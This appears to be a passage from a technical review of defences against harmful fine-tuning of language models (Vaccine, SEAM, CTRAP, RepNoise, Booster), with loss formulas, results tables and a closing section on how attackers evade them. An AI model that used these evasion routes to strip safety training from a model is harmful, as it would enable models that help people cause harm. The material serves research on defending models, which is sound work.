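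Vaccine, an earlier defence from the Booster team, trains the model on refusals, without harmful answers. It applies the most damaging disturbance it can find, within a set size, to the model's internal states and trains the model to refuse anyway. This is meant to prepare the model for similar shifts during later fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues found that Vaccine reduced harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.28 under their weakest attack but made little difference under the stronger ones.

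### Making the attack damage the model

SEAM and CTRAP let the attack proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general ability. An attacker must then choose between a weak attack that fails and a strong one that ruins the model.

SEAM comes from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. With $g_B$ for the gradient of the harmless loss, and their default weights, the loss is

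$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}} = -\log L_H(\theta) + L_R(\theta) + 0.01\,\cos(g_H, g_B)$$

The first term is for unlearning. Its gradient is $-g_H / L_H$, so its effect weakens as the harmful loss grows and is a tenth as strong at a loss of 10 as at a loss of 1. This slows gradient ascent much as NPO does, although the term has no lower bound. The second term is ordinary refusal training.

The third term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. An attacker's update of size $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by approximately

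$$-\eta\,\|g_H\|\,\|g_B\|\cos(g_H, g_B)$$

so a negative cosine makes the harmless loss rise. For example, let $\eta = 0.01$, with gradients of length 2 and 1 and a cosine of −0.5. One update lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.01. Over hundreds of updates, the damage could add up. The approximation also works in reverse. An honest customer's update on harmless data raises the harmful loss, which should help preserve safety.

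To train the cosine directly, the program would need to know how every weight affects the gradient at every other weight. That information is the Hessian matrix, and for a model with 7 billion weights it is far too big to compute. SEAM needs only the product of this matrix with a particular direction $v$, which it estimates from two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001$$

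Even so, training takes about three times as long with the cosine term as without it.

Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama2-7b-Chat, using 4,000 harmful BeaverTails examples and 4,000 from Alpaca. Their standard attack uses 1,000 harmful examples and 250 updates. In one version, they trained the defence on seven of BeaverTails' categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The table shows the harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, and average accuracy on four general tests.

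| Attack's learning rate | Original: harmfulness | Original: accuracy | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6% | 3.8 | 50.9% |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8% | 0.0 | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The original model became harmful and kept its ability, while the SEAM model lost nearly half its accuracy under the strongest attack. The attack with the lowest learning rate did best against SEAM. It narrowly met Wang and colleagues' criteria for a compromised model, which are harmfulness above 10 and accuracy above 30%. In another experiment, they varied the amount of data, the optimizer and the fine-tuning method, including LoRA, and report that no attack met both criteria.

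SEAM does little harm to a model's general performance before an attack. The version trained with all categories averaged 50.8% accuracy on the general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original model. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the original. It refused 16% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the original refused 24%.

An ablation removed SEAM's terms one at a time. Without the refusal term, the model's general ability was close to random guessing, which suggests that unlearning had ruined it during defence training. It is surprising that the refusal term prevents this, because it uses only harmful requests and SEAM has no ordinary retain loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals give the model something stable to produce after a harmful request while unlearning pushes the old answer away. Without the unlearning term, an attack damaged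 general ability less, because unlearning lengthens the attack and lets more harmful updates accumulate. Without the cosine term, which leaves only refusal training and unlearning, attacks left general ability largely intact.

CTRAP specifies the form of the collapse. Yi and colleagues choose a token $e$, such as "error", and define a loss that is low when the model predicts this token everywhere:

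$$L_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ come from ordinary conversations. Minimising $L_C$ at the current weights would produce a useless model, so CTRAP minimises it at the weights that one harmful update would produce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTRAP}} = L_A(\theta) + \lambda L_C(\theta - \alpha g_H)$$

$L_A$ is the loss on refusals and helpful conversations. The trained model should therefore answer normally, but a step in the harmful direction should bring it closer to repeating "error".

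The attacks that overcame NPO were much less effective against CTRAP. The table gives harmful scores averaged over attacks with 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 harmful examples.

| Model | Refusals only | Refusals and NPO | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.2 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4 | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 39.4 | 32.0 | 5.2 |

On Gemma, the largest attack raised CTRAP's score to 11.3, compared with 61.0 for refusals with NPO. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked, with average accuracy of 93.7% on SST2, 84.9% on news sorting and 40.7% on school mathematics, all close to the results for plain refusal training. Training was 2.8 times slower.

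The evidence that the model collapses is weaker. The main tests report harmful scores but not general ability after a harmful attack. One sample answer does consist almost entirely of the word "error". Yi and colleagues' graph shows the collapse loss rising during harmful fine-tuning, which they interpret as the trap working. But by their formula, the loss should fall as the model increasingly predicts "error". Either the graph shows a different quantity or the model was failing in some other way.

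### A comparison by another team

In most of these experiments, developers compared their own defence with rival ones. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster with plain refusal training. Ham, Choi and colleagues had a competing method of their own, but no stake in how these four ranked.

They aligned each model with 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmless examples. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8k, a school mathematics dataset. The harmful scores were as follows.

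| Defence | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | Average | Average GSM8k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 19.5 | 26.1 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 52.7% |
| RepNoise | 29.9 | 23.8 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 52.9% |
| Vaccine | 5.4 | 21.0 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 46.4% |
| Booster | 5.9 | 29.0 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 56.6% |

The averages for Vaccine and Booster depend almost entirely on their Llama results. On the other two models, both scored close to refusal training. On Llama, Vaccine also reduced accuracy on the customer's task to 23.2%, compared with 41.2% after refusal training, so some of its apparent safety may come from the model learning everything more slowly.

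Booster lost its advantage with more harmful data. On Llama3-8B, when half the customer's examples were harmful, Booster scored 75.0 and refusal training scored 71.3.

RepNoise performed worst on average, although it had looked by far the strongest in its designers' tests. An unlearning-based defence can do worse than plain refusal training for several reasons. The harmful score mostly measures willingness to answer, which refusal training targets directly. Unlearning and noise target the ability to produce the answer, and their updates interfere with refusal training because both change the same weights. Unlearned answers also have large gradients, so a few harmful examples can account for a large share of the update even in a batch of mostly mathematics problems.

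Rosati and colleagues also added RepNoise to a model that already had Meta's extensive safety training, whereas Ham and colleagues relied on 5,000 refusals. On Llama, the two methods were almost equally safe after fine-tuning on clean data (2.7 for RepNoise and 2.2 for refusal training), so RepNoise's disadvantage appeared only when the data contained harmful examples. Ham and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

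Filtering the customer's data made a bigger difference than the choice of defence. When Ham and colleagues screened the data with a version of Llama Guard 3 they had trained for the purpose, the average harmful score fell to between 1.4 and 3.4 for all four methods. They had trained the filter on BeaverTails, the source of the harmful examples, so it would probably catch fewer harmful examples in practice.

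### Can attackers avoid the added terms?

Each of these terms is designed to resist a particular kind of update, but an attacker who has the weights can choose another. The retest of RepNoise and TAR showed that changes as small as reordering the examples or altering the length of the warm-up could defeat them. Huang and colleagues call such failures "corner attack cases" and argue that research on alignment-stage defences should continue anyway. Their argument is reasonable for a fine-tuning service but much weaker for published weights, where an attacker can search for a corner case.

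Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why larger attacks succeed against RepNoise. They plotted gradients from harmful and harmless batches and found that RepNoise had scattered the harmful gradients without separating them from the harmless ones, so many updates could still average to a direction that helps the attacker. With SEAM, the two groups pointed in opposite directions. The explanation is plausible, but the plots are weak evidence for it because the main ones leave out the direction of greatest variation, along which the two groups were already apart in every model, including the undefended one.

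An attacker might get around SEAM by also training on harmless examples to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of harmful data and Alpaca. With 20% harmful data, the original model's harmfulness rose to 76.6 and SEAM's to 9.5, just under their limit of 10. SEAM's general accuracy was 50.8%, so it resisted the attack without collapsing. They also report that SEAM withstood an attacker who adds a loss on harmless tasks, but they leave to future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

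The same mixtures also help show whether collapse would hurt legitimate users. A company might fine-tune on customer messages without noticing that some contain abuse or dangerous advice. The result at 20% suggests that moderate contamination wouldn't destroy a SEAM model. After fine-tuning on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests, the model's general accuracy rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%.

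Someone with a good reason to train on mostly harmful text is at greater risk of collapsing the model. A safety team might want a model that writes realistic threats to test a content filter, and that training would trigger SEAM or CTRAP just as an attack would. Wang and colleagues say a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore. A provider could start again from its own copy, so the customer would lose only time and money if somebody noticed the damage before using the model.

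A trap that depends on harmful updates also does nothing until someone trains the model. Kuo and colleagues found that attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against TAR and SEAM, which had been below 10% in nearly every test, to between 16% and 96%. Adding their own objective to the defences' training cut the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.
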